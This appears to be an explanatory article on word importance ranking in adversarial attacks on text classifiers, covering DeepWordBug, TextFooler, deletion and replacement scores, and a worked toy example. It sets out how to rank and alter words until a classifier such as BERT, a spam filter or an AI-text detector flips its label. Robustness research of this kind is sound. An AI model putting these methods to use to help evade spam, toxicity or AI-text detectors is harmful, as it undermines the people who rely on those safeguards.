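# Word importance ranking in adversarial attacks on text classifiers

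## How attacks on text classifiers use a ranking of words

Word importance ranking orders the words of a text by a score of how much each matters to a given classifier's output on that text. Many adversarial attacks on text classifiers begin with this ranking, then alter the top-ranked words until the classifier changes its prediction. There are several ways to compute the score, and they can rank different words first in the same text.

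### Classifiers and adversarial texts

A text classifier gives a text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative, or one of four news topics. Most classifiers compute a probability for every label and pick the largest. The model under attack is called the target classifier, and F(x) denotes the probability it gives, for a text x, to the label it predicted for the original text. If it labels the original review positive, F(x) is the probability of "positive" for every rewritten version x, and the attacker tries to lower that probability.

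An adversarial text is a correctly classified text that has been altered so that the classifier gives it a different label, though a human reader would see no reason for the change in label. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, require the predicted label to change and the similarity between the two texts to be at least a threshold ε. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, instead cap the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one text into the other. In one of their examples, changes such as "nwes" for "news" and "thuosands" for "thousands" lower the classifier's spam score for a spam email from 1.00 to 0.14.

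Other attackers swap whole words. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on a classifier that had labelled a review complaining of "terrible acting" negative with 78.0% confidence. After the attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and changed a few more words, the classifier labelled the review positive with 59.8% confidence. Twenty volunteers then labelled 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment, which suggests that the changes, though visible, rarely mislead people.

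Researchers run such attacks mostly to measure robustness. They report the attack success rate (the share of attacked texts for which the prediction changes) or the after-attack accuracy (the classifier's accuracy on the texts after the attacker alters them). Jin and colleagues reduced the accuracy of BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, from 97.0% to 6.6% on Yelp reviews. A drop that large shows that the classifier is fragile. A failed attack is much weaker evidence of robustness, because an adversarial text may exist that the attacker did not find. *S-GBT* (2026) therefore aims for a certificate, which is a proof that the label holds on every text that synonym substitution can produce from the original.

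Altered texts can also go back into the training data, a practice that researchers call adversarial training. The early results vary a lot:

- Gao and colleagues trained on 20,000 adversarial samples together with their originals. Accuracy on adversarial samples rose from around 12% to 62%, at the price of a slight fall on normal text.
- Jin and colleagues retrained BERT and attacked it again. After-attack accuracy on movie reviews went from 11.5% to 18.7%.
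- Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 adversarial reviews to the training set and found no benefit on the test set.

The kind of change may explain part of the difference. The word-based classifier converts nearly all of Gao's misspellings to the same "unknown" token, which a model can be trained to handle, while synonyms vary widely.

Defenders can also use the ranking. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) describes a detector that masks the most important words in a suspect text. The detector works only if the ranking puts the words an attacker altered near the top.

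### Why text is harder to perturb than an image

Attacks on image classifiers came first. They rely on pixel values being continuous and on people not noticing when many pixels change slightly. The fast gradient sign method, a standard image attack, takes the derivative of the classifier's loss with respect to every pixel and moves each pixel by a small fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. The result is still an image and looks the same to a person.

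Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) point out in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, that people easily notice a changed character or word, and that a spelling or grammar checker may undo the change before the text reaches the classifier. Small edits can also change what a text means. Deleting one "not" can reverse the sentiment of a sentence, whereas changing one pixel in a picture of a cat does not make it a picture of another animal.

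Another problem is that words are discrete. A neural classifier maps each word to a vector of numbers, called its embedding, and the derivative with respect to that vector gives a direction in which to move it. But the vocabulary is finite, so a small step in that direction ends at a point that corresponds to no word.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried to get around this. Their classifier labelled movie reviews with a dictionary of 10,000 words, each a vector of 128 coordinates. They chose a word in the review and replaced it with the dictionary word that lay most nearly in the direction of the derivative, judged by the signs of the coordinates. They repeated this until the label changed. The attack succeeded on all 2,000 training reviews, changing about 9 words in reviews that averaged 71, though the model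 had learned these reviews perfectly and its accuracy on new ones was only 78%. A review that began "I wouldn't rent this one" turned into "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." The classifier labelled this as positive, but a human reader would not take it for praise and would notice that something was wrong with the sentence.

Replacing a word with its nearest neighbour in embedding space does not fix the method either. Gao and colleagues note that neighbouring vectors are not guaranteed to represent words with similar meanings, so the replacement may be irrelevant to the text.

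The gradient is a poor guide to choosing a word's replacement, but it may still help identify which word to attack. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) notes that because a word cannot be moved along its gradient, analysts usually treat the gradient's size as a sign of the word's significance and ignore its direction. The gradient then serves as another way to rank words, and a different method has to choose the replacements.

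### What the attacker can see

Computing a gradient requires access to the inside of the model. In a white-box setting, the attacker can inspect the model's weights and gradients. In a black-box setting, the attacker sees only outputs and learns about the classifier through queries. A query is one text submitted to the classifier and the output it returns. Gao and colleagues give the example of Google's Perspective API, which rates how toxic a message is. Anyone could send it a text, but the model stayed on Google's servers.

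Black-box settings differ in how much each query returns. Jin and colleagues assume a soft-label setting, in which the attacker receives the label and the confidence scores. This is enough to compute F and to see it move by a few hundredths when one word changes. In a hard-label setting, the classifier returns only its chosen label. Ranking words is much harder there, because most single-word changes leave the label the same and so reveal almost nothing about which word counted for more.

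Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, state that most real-world services do not provide confidence scores. They offer no survey, but if they are right, most ranking attacks assume the less common setting. They add that queries cost money and that sending many similar inputs raises the attacker's risk of exposure. Both are reasons to measure how many queries an attack uses as well as how often it succeeds.

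### Score first, then alter

*TextAttack* (2020), a software framework for such attacks, divides an attack into four components: a goal function that determines whether the attack has succeeded, constraints that define which altered texts are valid, a transformation that generates possible changes, and a search method that selects among them. Word importance ranking is part of the search method. Gao and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both use it in two-step attacks, which differ mainly in how the second step proceeds and when it stops.

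DeepWordBug, the attack of Gao and colleagues, first scores every word by how the classifier's output changes when the text is altered, for example by replacing the word with an "unknown" token, and sorts the words by descending score. It then goes down the list and misspells each word with a single small edit, for example turning "Artist" into "Artsit", "Arxist", "Artst" or "Articst". A misspelled word is almost never in the dictionary of a word-based classifier, so the classifier treats it as unknown, while a person can still read it. The attack stops when the edits have used up the permitted edit distance, which was 30 in the main experiments. It saves queries by using them only for scoring and not to check whether the label has changed, but it may therefore keep misspelling words well after the label has changed.

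TextFooler, from Jin and colleagues, scores each word by deleting it, sorts the words, and drops stop words such as "the" and "when". For the word at the top of the list it then does the following:

1. Collect up to 50 synonyms, using word vectors that their makers tuned to place synonyms close together.
2. Keep the synonyms with the same part of speech as the original word.
3. Put each one into the text and discard those that shift the meaning of the text too far, according to a separate sentence-similarity model.
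4. Query the target classifier with every text that is left.

If any of these texts changes the label, the attack returns the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that lowers F the most, if any does, and moves to the next word. The attack fails if it reaches the end of the list without changing the label.

Both attacks assume, as Jin and colleagues state explicitly, that only some words in a text strongly influence the prediction. This may not hold for every classifier. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports a word-swap attack on a detector of AI-generated text. At each step the attack kept the substitution that lowered the detector's score the most, but on 49 of 50 texts no substitution lowered it enough to be worth making. The paper interprets this as a sign that the signal is spread over the whole text. The evidence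 is suggestive at best, because the sample is small and a probability very close to 1 moves little under any single change. If a classifier does work this way, ranking words is of little use against it, because no word is much more important than the others.

### How many altered texts there are

Why bother with a ranking, when the attacker could simply try everything? Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give the count. Take a text of W words in which every word has T possible substitutes. Each word can stay as it is or become one of its T substitutes, which makes T + 1 options per word and (T + 1)^W texts in all. One of them is the original, so the number of altered texts is

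(T + 1)^W − 1.

For a sentence of 20 words with 5 substitutes each, this comes to

6^20 − 1 = 3,656,158,440,062,975,

or about 3.7 million billion. At a thousand queries per second the attacker would need some 116,000 years to try them all. Constraints on grammar and meaning rule out many of these texts, though nowhere near enough to make exhaustive search practical for a text of ordinary length.

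With a ranking, attacking the same 20-word sentence takes at most 121 queries: one on the original text, 20 to score the words, and up to 100 to try five substitutes for each word, one word at a time. Yoo and colleagues put the growth at W × T, the number of words times the number of substitutes per word, so doubling the length of the text roughly doubles the number of queries. TextFooler, which tries more synonyms per word, used a similar number in practice, with 166 queries per text against BERT on movie-review sentences averaging 20 words.

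An attacker who follows a ranking leaves almost all of the possible combinations of alterations untried. Both attacks compute their scores from the original text and keep the order fixed, even though the first alteration may change how much the remaining words matter. Guo and colleagues object to greedy attacks in the label-only setting because a search that settles on a choice at one position and never revisits it can rule out good solutions. The objection seems to apply just as well to a fixed ranking. Search methods that reconsider every position at each step avoid part of the problem but need many more queries.

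### A classifier small enough to work by hand

A made-up classifier with two filters makes all of this concrete. The text is "good plot superb cast dull ending". One filter responds to praise and the other to blame, and they give the words these values:

| | good | plot | superb | cast | dull | ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise filter | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blame filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

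Any other word, including a misspelling or an "unknown" token, gets 0 from both. Each filter keeps only its maximum over the text, as in a simple convolutional network, where a pooling layer passes on the strongest response and drops the rest. The classifier then computes

z = praise − blame, and F = 1/(1 + e^−z),

where F is the probability of "positive". Above 0.5 the label is positive, and below 0.5 it is negative.

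On the full text, the praise filter keeps the 3 from "superb" and the blame filter keeps the 1 from "dull", so z = 3 − 1 = 2, F = 0.881, and the label is positive. On an empty text, both filters give 0, so z = 0 and F = 0.5, which is a tie.

Suppose the attacker may misspell any of the six words, in one way each. Then W = 6 and T = 1, and there are 2^6 − 1 = 63 altered texts, few enough to check by hand. Of these, 8 change the label to negative. In all 8, "good" and "superb" are misspelled and "dull" is intact. They differ only in which of the words "plot", "cast" and "ending" are misspelled, and those words have no effect. The smallest change is "godo plot suprb cast dull ending". In that text, praise is 0 and blame is 1, so z = −1 and F = 0.269. An attacker who works down a list therefore does best with a ranking that puts "good" and "superb" in the first two places.

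## Scores from replacing or deleting one word

The most direct way to measure a word's importance is to remove it from the text, query the classifier again and see how far F falls. DeepWordBug and TextFooler both rank words this way, though they remove the word differently.

### The replacement score

Gao and colleagues derive their score from the way a white-box attacker would treat an image. If the attacker changes one feature xᵢ slightly, to xᵢ′, the partial derivative of F predicts the effect:

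F(x′) − F(x) ≈ (xᵢ′ − xᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

The bracket is the distance the feature moves, and the derivative is the rate at which F changes along the way. A black-box attacker cannot compute the derivative. But the left-hand side takes only two queries, one on each text, so Gao and colleagues measure it directly. They reverse the sign so that a fall in F counts as positive. The result is the replacement score, which they call the Replace-1 Score:

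replacement score of word i = F(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(x₁, …, xᵢ′, …, xₙ)

The score depends on the choice of xᵢ′. "Superb" would probably score higher when replaced with "awful" than with "fine", and trying every word in the dictionary would take far too many queries. Gao and colleagues therefore use the "unknown" token as xᵢ′ for every word, which makes the scores comparable. Their attack misspells words, and a word-based classifier treats a misspelled word as unknown too, so the replacement score is exactly the fall in F that the misspelling will cause, at least for the first word the attacker misspells.

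The formula holds only for small steps, and swapping a word for the unknown token is a large one, so the score is not just a cruder version of the derivative, despite this derivation. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) works in the opposite direction, starting from deletion and using the gradient to approximate it. It defines a word's importance by the effect of deleting it, then saves computation by estimating that effect as the dot product of the word's embedding and the gradient. This is the formula above with the zero vector as xᵢ′ and the sign reversed. The paper reports that the estimate selected the same words for removal as deleting every word in turn.

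### The deletion score

The deletion score leaves a shorter text instead of a substitute:

deletion score of word i = F(x) − F(x without word i)

Jin and colleagues use this score in TextFooler, with an extra term for deletions that change the predicted label. The idea predates TextFooler. Feng and colleagues call it "leave-one-out" and credit it to Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), who used it in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* to interpret neural networks.

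Representation erasure removes some part of what a network works with and measures the effect on the output. The part may be a word, a hidden unit or one coordinate of a word's vector. Let S(x) = −log P(x), where P(x) is the probability of the correct label. The importance of the part is then the relative change

(S(x without the part) − S(x)) / S(x),

averaged over many texts. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, but the scores in the paper's tables fit this one.) On a single correctly classified text, this puts words in the same order as the deletion score, because S rises whenever F falls. Averages over many texts can differ, since the relative change gives far more weight to falls from near certainty. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 scores 9.5 and a fall from 0.60 to 0.51 scores 0.3, though F drops by 0.09 in both.

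Li and colleagues compared three networks trained on movie-review sentences. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions and keeps a memory of what it has read, and 3.3 in a simpler recurrent network. The score therefore depends on the classifier as much as on the word. Some words scored below zero, meaning the classifier did better without them. "Bonehead" scored −0.82 in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive sentence. An attacker should leave such words unchanged, because they already push the classifier away from the correct label.

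The made-up classifier gives these scores for "good plot superb cast dull ending", where F is 0.881:

| Word taken out | F without it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.731 | 0.150 |
| good | 0.881 | 0 |
| plot, cast or ending | 0.881 | 0 |
| dull | 0.953 | −0.072 |

Replacing a word and deleting it give the same score here because both filters output 0 for an unknown token and ignore word order. In a real network, the two scores may differ.

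### Four ways to take a word out

BERT and most later language models do not keep a dictionary of whole words. They split text into subwords, so that a rare word becomes several familiar pieces. This matters for the choice of method:

| Method | Length | Grammar | In a subword model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the word | One word shorter, and later words move up a place | The neighbours close up, which may break the sentence or change its meaning | All the word's pieces vanish and nothing unfamiliar appears |
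| Unknown token | Same number of words | A gap where the word stood | Rare in training, because the pieces can spell almost any word |
| Mask token | Same number of words | A gap where the word stood | Familiar from pretraining, when BERT learned to guess masked words, but normally absent when the classifier learned its task |
| Zero vector | Same number of words | A gap where the word stood | Each piece keeps its position, but its vector holds no information |

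A black-box attacker cannot use the zero vector, because it exists only inside the network. The attacker can use the mask token only if the service's software recognises it in typed input.

Published attacks differ in whether they delete or replace the word, even when they claim to use the same score. Jin and colleagues describe deletion in their paper, but a user on the project's GitHub page pointed out that the released code replaces the word with an out-of-vocabulary marker. The respondent wrote that both methods had been tested and the difference "is not obvious", but gave no figures. The user also believed that BERT would split the marker into four pieces, which the respondent doubted. If the user was right, BERT receives four odd fragments in place of each replaced word.

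The confusion about TextFooler's calculation continues in later work. *BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) says that it follows this calculation, and it substitutes an out-of-vocabulary token. *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?* (Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya, 2024) cites the same formula and substitutes the mask token. The TextAttack version of TextFooler deletes the word, although a comment in TextAttack's ranking code describes the unknown-token option as the reimplementation of TextFooler.

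This affects comparisons such as the one by Zhu and colleagues, who ran their TextFooler baseline in TextAttack. If they used the current recipe, their attack and the baseline ranked words by different scores. The effect may well be small, but it would be mixed in with the improvement they attribute to their search method.

### When one word covers for another

In the table above, "good" has the same score as three words that have no effect at all, yet the attacker has to misspell it to change the label. The 2 that "good" gives the praise filter doesn't reach the output as long as "superb" gives it a 3.

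After "superb" is deleted, F is 0.731. Deleting "good" as well lowers F to 0.269 and changes the label. The score of "good" is therefore 0.462, up from 0 on the original text and about three times what "superb" scored there. In this example, a fixed ranking is out of date after one deletion.

An attacker who breaks the tie at random will alter an average of 3.5 words before the label changes, although 2 would be enough. DeepWordBug would misspell the useless words too. TextFooler would leave them unchanged because no synonym lowers F, but it would still use queries to test the synonyms.

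Feng and colleagues found the same thing in a real network that answered questions about a paragraph. They repeatedly deleted the question's least important word and rescored the rest. One question began as "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" At the second step "advertisement" was the most important word, and at the third it was the least important. They call this second-order sensitivity, meaning that removing one word hardly changes the output but greatly changes the scores of the other words. They give examples but do not measure how often it happens.

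Rescoring the remaining words after every alteration works in the made-up example, but it fails when two words are equally strong. If the text had "great" in place of "good", and "great" was worth 3 like "superb", removing either word would leave F at 0.881. No word would then have a positive score, so the attacker would have no basis for choosing which word to change first.

Li and colleagues avoid this by looking for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. Checking every set is impractical for long texts, so they train a second model by reinforcement learning to choose which words to remove. Its basic reward is 1 divided by the number of words removed if the label changes, and 0 if it does not. On hotel reviews, this produced sensible-looking phrases, but training a second model is much slower than the quick ranking that attackers want.

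### Negation

The text "not bad" causes a different problem. Suppose the blame filter scores "bad" at 2, and the praise filter, which also scores word pairs, scores "not bad" at 4. Then z = 4 − 2 = 2 and F = 0.881.

- Deleting "not" leaves "bad", with z = −2 and F = 0.119. The score of "not" is 0.762.
- Deleting "bad" leaves "not", with z = 0 and F = 0.5. The score of "bad" is 0.381.

The two scores add up to 1.14, more than a probability can fall, but deleting both words lowers F by only 0.381. Scores for single words overstate the effect of words that work as a unit. They also understate the effect of words that duplicate each other. The scores for "good" and "superb" add up to 0.150, but deleting both lowers F by 0.612.

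The ranking puts "not" first, and the classifier does depend on it. Whether this helps the attacker depends on how the attack then changes the word. DeepWordBug can misspell it as "nto", which a reader will still understand. A word-swap attack has no good substitute, because one that loses the negation also changes the correct label. TextFooler avoids this problem because the stop words it drops include "not", "no" and "never", according to the list that TextAttack takes from the released code.

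Ghosh and colleagues keep stop words in their attacks on classifiers for 12 Indian languages because they did not have reliable stop-word lists for all of these languages and observed that stop words were crucial for correct predictions. Since their attack changes single characters, it can alter a negation without replacing the whole word.

### Texts that nobody would write

A common objection to both scores is that a text with a word missing is unlike anything in the training data. F may fall because the classifier has lost evidence or because the input is unusual, and the score does not distinguish between these causes. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) notes that the model may no longer be able to interpret the remaining text, which is a greater concern for models that handle grammar better.

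In an example from Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, a classifier rated "It's also, clearly, great fun." positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with BERT's padding token, which normally fills up short texts, lowered the probability to 0.890. The comma is unlikely to be evidence of a good film. In other sentences, the same procedure gave high scores to punctuation and to the word "to".

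However, strange input does not always lower F. Feng and colleagues repeatedly removed the least important word as long as the prediction stayed the same, in tasks that involved answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about an image, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On average, about two words were left, and the models were often about as confident as before. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

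Human readers were given 200 reduced examples per task to test whether the remaining words still carried the meaning. On the image questions, their accuracy fell from 76% with the full text to 41% with the reduced text. For sentence pairs where the second followed from the first, it fell from 76% to 28%. When readers compared the reduced texts with texts cut to the same length at random, they preferred each about equally often. So a low score does not show that a word is unimportant to the meaning. However, the models predated BERT, and the experiment removed nearly every word, which changes the input far more than removing one.

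Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a better argument. They say that, for a given trained model, replacing the word certainly caused the fall in F. They worry about where the model's reaction to the replacement comes from. If BERT were trained to judge the sentiment of single words, replacing the word with the mask token would always leave only the mask, so every score would depend on F(mask). The training data never contained the mask, so this value would come largely from the random starting weights and the training settings. Two copies of a classifier could agree on every real text and still give the same word different scores.

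They also measured how much the method of removal matters. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on movie-review sentences and on sentence pairs. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and compared accuracy. The removed tokens were the same for every method, so any difference came from the method:

- The mask token and the attention mask, a setting that makes the network ignore a token, did best.
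- Removing the tokens outright cost RoBERTa up to 4.7 points more than the attention mask on movie reviews.
- The zero vector cost BERT up to 10.5 points more than the mask token on movie reviews.

A ranking removes one word at a time, so the differences there are probably smaller, though one word can be a tenth of a short sentence.

It is less clear how much this matters to an attacker. A ranking needs only the order of the words, which would stay the same if the strangeness of the altered text lowered F equally for every removal. But some removals produce stranger text than others. Deleting a verb usually makes a sentence ungrammatical, while deleting an adjective often does not, so verbs may rank too high. The effect on an attack also depends on how it then changes the words. DeepWordBug introduces misspellings, which are also strange input, so the classifier's response to strangeness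 is part of what the attacker wants to measure. TextFooler aims to produce natural text, so scores from unnatural text are a less reliable guide.

### Remedies

One remedy is to fill the gap with words that could plausibly stand there. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, sample replacements from a language model. Kim and colleagues average over them. In place of F(x without word i), they compute

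Σ p(v) × F(x with v in place of word i),

where the sum runs over the words v in the vocabulary and p(v) is BERT's estimate of how likely v is in that position. They then compare log odds rather than probabilities, which does not affect the order of the words within a text. BERT's vocabulary has over 30,000 entries, so they skip those with a likelihood below 0.00001.

In the made-up example, if the language model gave "superb" a likelihood of 0.2 and neutral words the other 0.8, the average would be 0.2 × 0.881 + 0.8 × 0.731 = 0.761, and the score of "superb" would fall from 0.150 to 0.120. A predictable word scores lower because the language model often puts the same word back.

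Kim and colleagues tested the method on movie-review sentences. Words that human annotators had marked as neutral scored 0.053 on average, against 0.175 with the padding token. They also replaced the top-ranked words one after another, up to 20% of the text, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's probability, where a lower area means a better ranking. The area was 0.497 for averaging, 0.517 for the unknown token and 0.528 for the padding token. The gain is modest, and the test favours their method because BERT also supplied the replacement words.

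In the experiment of Hase and colleagues, by contrast, averaging over plausible words was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best method. That may not be a fair test either, because when most of a sentence is missing, a language model can fill it with natural text that suggests the wrong label. For an attacker, the extra queries are the more serious obstacle, since each plausible word requires one.

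Other remedies change the classifier. Hase and colleagues add a copy of each training text with most of its tokens removed and the label unchanged. This improved accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between methods of removal, but lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by an average of 0.7 points. It also changed how important words appeared. On yes/no questions about a passage, they searched for the tokens whose removal most reduced the probability of the predicted answer. Removing these tokens lowered that probability by 56 points in the ordinary models and 32 in the retrained ones, which suggests that much of the original drop occurred because the input was strange.

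Feng and colleagues instead fine-tuned their models to be uncertain about reduced texts. Ordinary accuracy stayed about the same, and the models needed more words to keep their prediction. For questions about a paragraph, the average rose from 2.3 words to 5.0. An attacker cannot retrain someone else's classifier, so only its owner can use either remedy.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes a correction that leaves the classifier unchanged. The paper measures the bias by how much the classifier's overall predictions shift when features are missing, and it corrects the output probabilities accordingly. The method needs only those probabilities from the model, so a black-box attacker who receives them could use it. It may improve the ranking only slightly, if at all. If the correction applies the same increasing function of F to every text with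 a word missing, it changes the size of the scores but not their order.

None of these corrections to the input or output helps with redundancy. Whichever neutral word replaces "good", the praise filter still gets its 3 from "superb", so "good" still scores 0.

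## The extra term when deleting a word changes the label

The deletion score uses just the original label's probability, but an attack succeeds only when another label becomes more probable. When deleting a single word changes the prediction, Jin and colleagues add a term for the new label to the score.

Let N(x) be the probability of the new label, meaning the one the classifier predicts once the word is gone. The score of word i then has two cases:

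- If the label stays the same, the score is F(x) − F(x without word i).
- If the label changes, the score is [F(x) − F(x without word i)] + [N(x without word i) − N(x)].

The first bracket is the deletion score. The second is the label-change term, which is the probability that the new label gains.

Jin and colleagues give no specific reason for the term. They say only that the ranking should find the words with the most influence on the prediction, so that the attack alters few words and preserves the meaning. Rearranging the second case suggests a motive:

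[F(x) − N(x)] − [F(x without word i) − N(x without word i)]

The first bracket is now the original label's lead over the new label before the deletion, and the second is that lead after it. The score is how much the deletion reduces the lead, which an attacker has to bring below zero to change the label.

The term needs no extra queries, because the query that returns F can return the other probabilities too. But the classifier has to report a probability for every label. If a service gives a confidence score only for its top label, the attacker cannot compute N(x).

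*TextFool*, an earlier manuscript of the same paper by Jin, Jin and colleagues, already contains the extra term but replaces each word with the unknown token instead of deleting it. This may be why the released code replaces words although the published paper describes deletion.

### Where the score fits into TextFooler

TextFooler filters out stop words only after it has scored every word, so it uses queries on words it will never alter. Jin and colleagues say the filter protects the grammar, but one of their examples of a stop word is "none", which can decide a label. Deleting "none of" from "none of the jokes work" turns a complaint into praise. The stop-word list in TextAttack also includes "nothing", "nobody", "without" and "too".

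Deleting such a word is especially likely to change the label, so the filter may discard many of the words that get the extra term. In the "not bad" example, deleting "not" lowers F from 0.881 to 0.119. The probability of "negative" rises by the same amount, so the extra term doubles the score of "not" from 0.762 to 1.52. The filter then drops "not", and the only target left is "bad", which scores 0.381.

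Skipping negations makes sense for a word-swap attack, but a classifier that relies too heavily on negation may then look more robust under TextFooler than it is.

For each remaining word, TextFooler looks for synonyms whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word's vector. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The 0.7 limit comes from the paper, and the released code may set a looser one. TextFooler later checks the meaning of the altered text with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole text into one vector.

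As described, this check compares the new text with the original, but the printed algorithm compares it with the text as altered so far. Under the algorithm's version, several small shifts in meaning could each pass the check and add up to a large one.

The attack chooses substitutes using F alone, without the label-change term, until some synonym changes the label. In one review, it replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". These replacements changed the label that an LSTM gave the review, though the sentence means almost the same.

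### When the term changes the order

Jin and colleagues do not discuss when the term affects the ranking. The arithmetic below is not theirs, but it follows from their formula.

With two labels, the extra term never changes the word ranking. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the new label gains what the original label loses, and the term doubles the deletion score. Deleting a word changes the label exactly when it pushes the original label's probability below 0.5, so the words that change the label already rank above all the others. Doubling their scores keeps them there, in the same order.

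In "good plot superb cast dull ending", deleting "superb" lowers F the most, to 0.731, so no single deletion changes the label. The extra term therefore does not apply, and the scores stay the same.

With three labels, the order can change. Suppose the classifier gives a text the probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the attacker deletes word A or word B:

| | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Deletion score | Score with the term |
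|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | | |
| Without A | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Without B | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The deletion score ranks B first because F falls further when B is deleted. But the drop in label 1's probability is split between the other two labels, so label 1 still has the highest probability. Deleting A lowers label 1's probability by less but changes the prediction to label 2. The extra term therefore adds 0.46 − 0.30 = 0.16 to the score of A, which puts A first.

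This kind of reversal requires a word like B, whose deletion pushes F below 0.5 without changing the label. If F starts at 0.95, deleting a single word will rarely lower it that far. The term should therefore matter mostly for texts the classifier was already unsure about.

The term can also make the ranking worse. Suppose the probabilities start at 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05:

- Deleting word C gives 0.335, 0.340 and 0.325. The label changes, but label 2 has lost 0.13 as well, so the term is negative and the score is 0.145 − 0.13 = 0.015.
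- Deleting word D gives 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The label stays the same and the score is 0.08.

D now ranks above C, although only C changes the label. The deletion score alone would have put C first. The order changes because the formula measures C by the fall in the original label's lead but D by the fall in F, which is a different quantity. An attacker could avoid this by ranking every word by the original label's lead over the highest-scoring other label after deletion, lowest first. Only a deletion that changes the label makes that lead negative, so label-changing words would always come first.

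TextFooler's choice of substitutes has a similar weakness. If one synonym gives class probabilities of 0.44, 0.43 and 0.13 and another gives 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31, the attack keeps the second because its F is lower, even though the first is much closer to changing the label.

Four of the seven datasets that Jin and colleagues tested have two labels, so the term cannot have affected the ranking there. The other three are AG's News, which has four news topics, and SNLI and MultiNLI, which contain sentence pairs. For each pair, the classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The term probably applies most often to these pairs, because each word is a large part of the input. The texts average only 8 words in SNLI and 11 in MultiNLI.

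### A reversed sign and other versions

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BufferSearch*, say that they follow TextFooler's ranking, but they print the second bracket the other way round, as N(x) − N(x without word i). With two labels, this cancels the first bracket exactly:

[F(x) − F(x without word i)] + [(1 − F(x)) − (1 − F(x without word i))] = 0

Every label-changing word would score zero and rank below any word whose deletion lowers F even slightly. In "not bad", the score of "not" would be 0 instead of 1.52. In the three-label example, A would score 0.06 − 0.16 = −0.10 and rank below B.

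All three of their datasets have two labels, and their attack alters only the top-ranked share of words, so the printed formula could exclude the most decisive words. Yet their attack does almost as well as TextFooler. On movie-review sentences, it lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.4% to 10.5%, and TextFooler lowered it to 9.5%. This suggests that the error is in the printed formula and not in the code. The evidence is weak, though, because the wrong sign would do little harm if few single deletions changed the label. Anyone who reimplements the attack from the paper should check the sign.

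Zhu and colleagues give the term the correct sign. So does the code for BAE, a word-swap attack, in OpenAttack, another software framework for attacks on text classifiers. However, that code inserts an unknown token after each word without removing the word, so it measures how the classifier reacts to an insertion at that point rather than how important the word is.

TextAttack's version of TextFooler leaves the term out. It ranks words by 1 minus the probability of the original label, which gives the same order as the deletion score. *BeamAttack* includes the term, but the TextFooler baseline that Zhu and colleagues ran in TextAttack presumably did not, so the two rankings could also differ for this reason on their two datasets of sentence pairs.

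*LimeAttack* (2023) also gives the plain deletion score as the traditional method. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) masks each word and measures the drop in the correct label's logit, the network's raw score before it is converted to a probability. It does not add an extra term when the label changes either.

No published experiment seems to compare the same attack with and without the term. Jin and colleagues tested attacking words in random order and, separately, removing the similarity check, but neither test isolates the term's effect. Comparing their results with TextAttack's would not isolate it either, because the two versions of the attack also differ in how they delete words and in their similarity limits.

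A proper test of the extra term would need a dataset with at least three labels and should report how often deleting a single word changes the label. The term may still have little effect on the attack success rate, because a text whose label depends on one word is probably easy to attack under either ranking. It may do more to reduce the number of altered words.

### What TextFooler achieved

Jin and colleagues attacked up to 1,000 test examples from each dataset. These are their results against BERT:

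| Dataset | Labels | Average words | Accuracy before | After-attack accuracy | Words altered | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie-review sentences | 2 | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| Fake news | 2 | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| AG's News | 4 | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
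| SNLI | 3 | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
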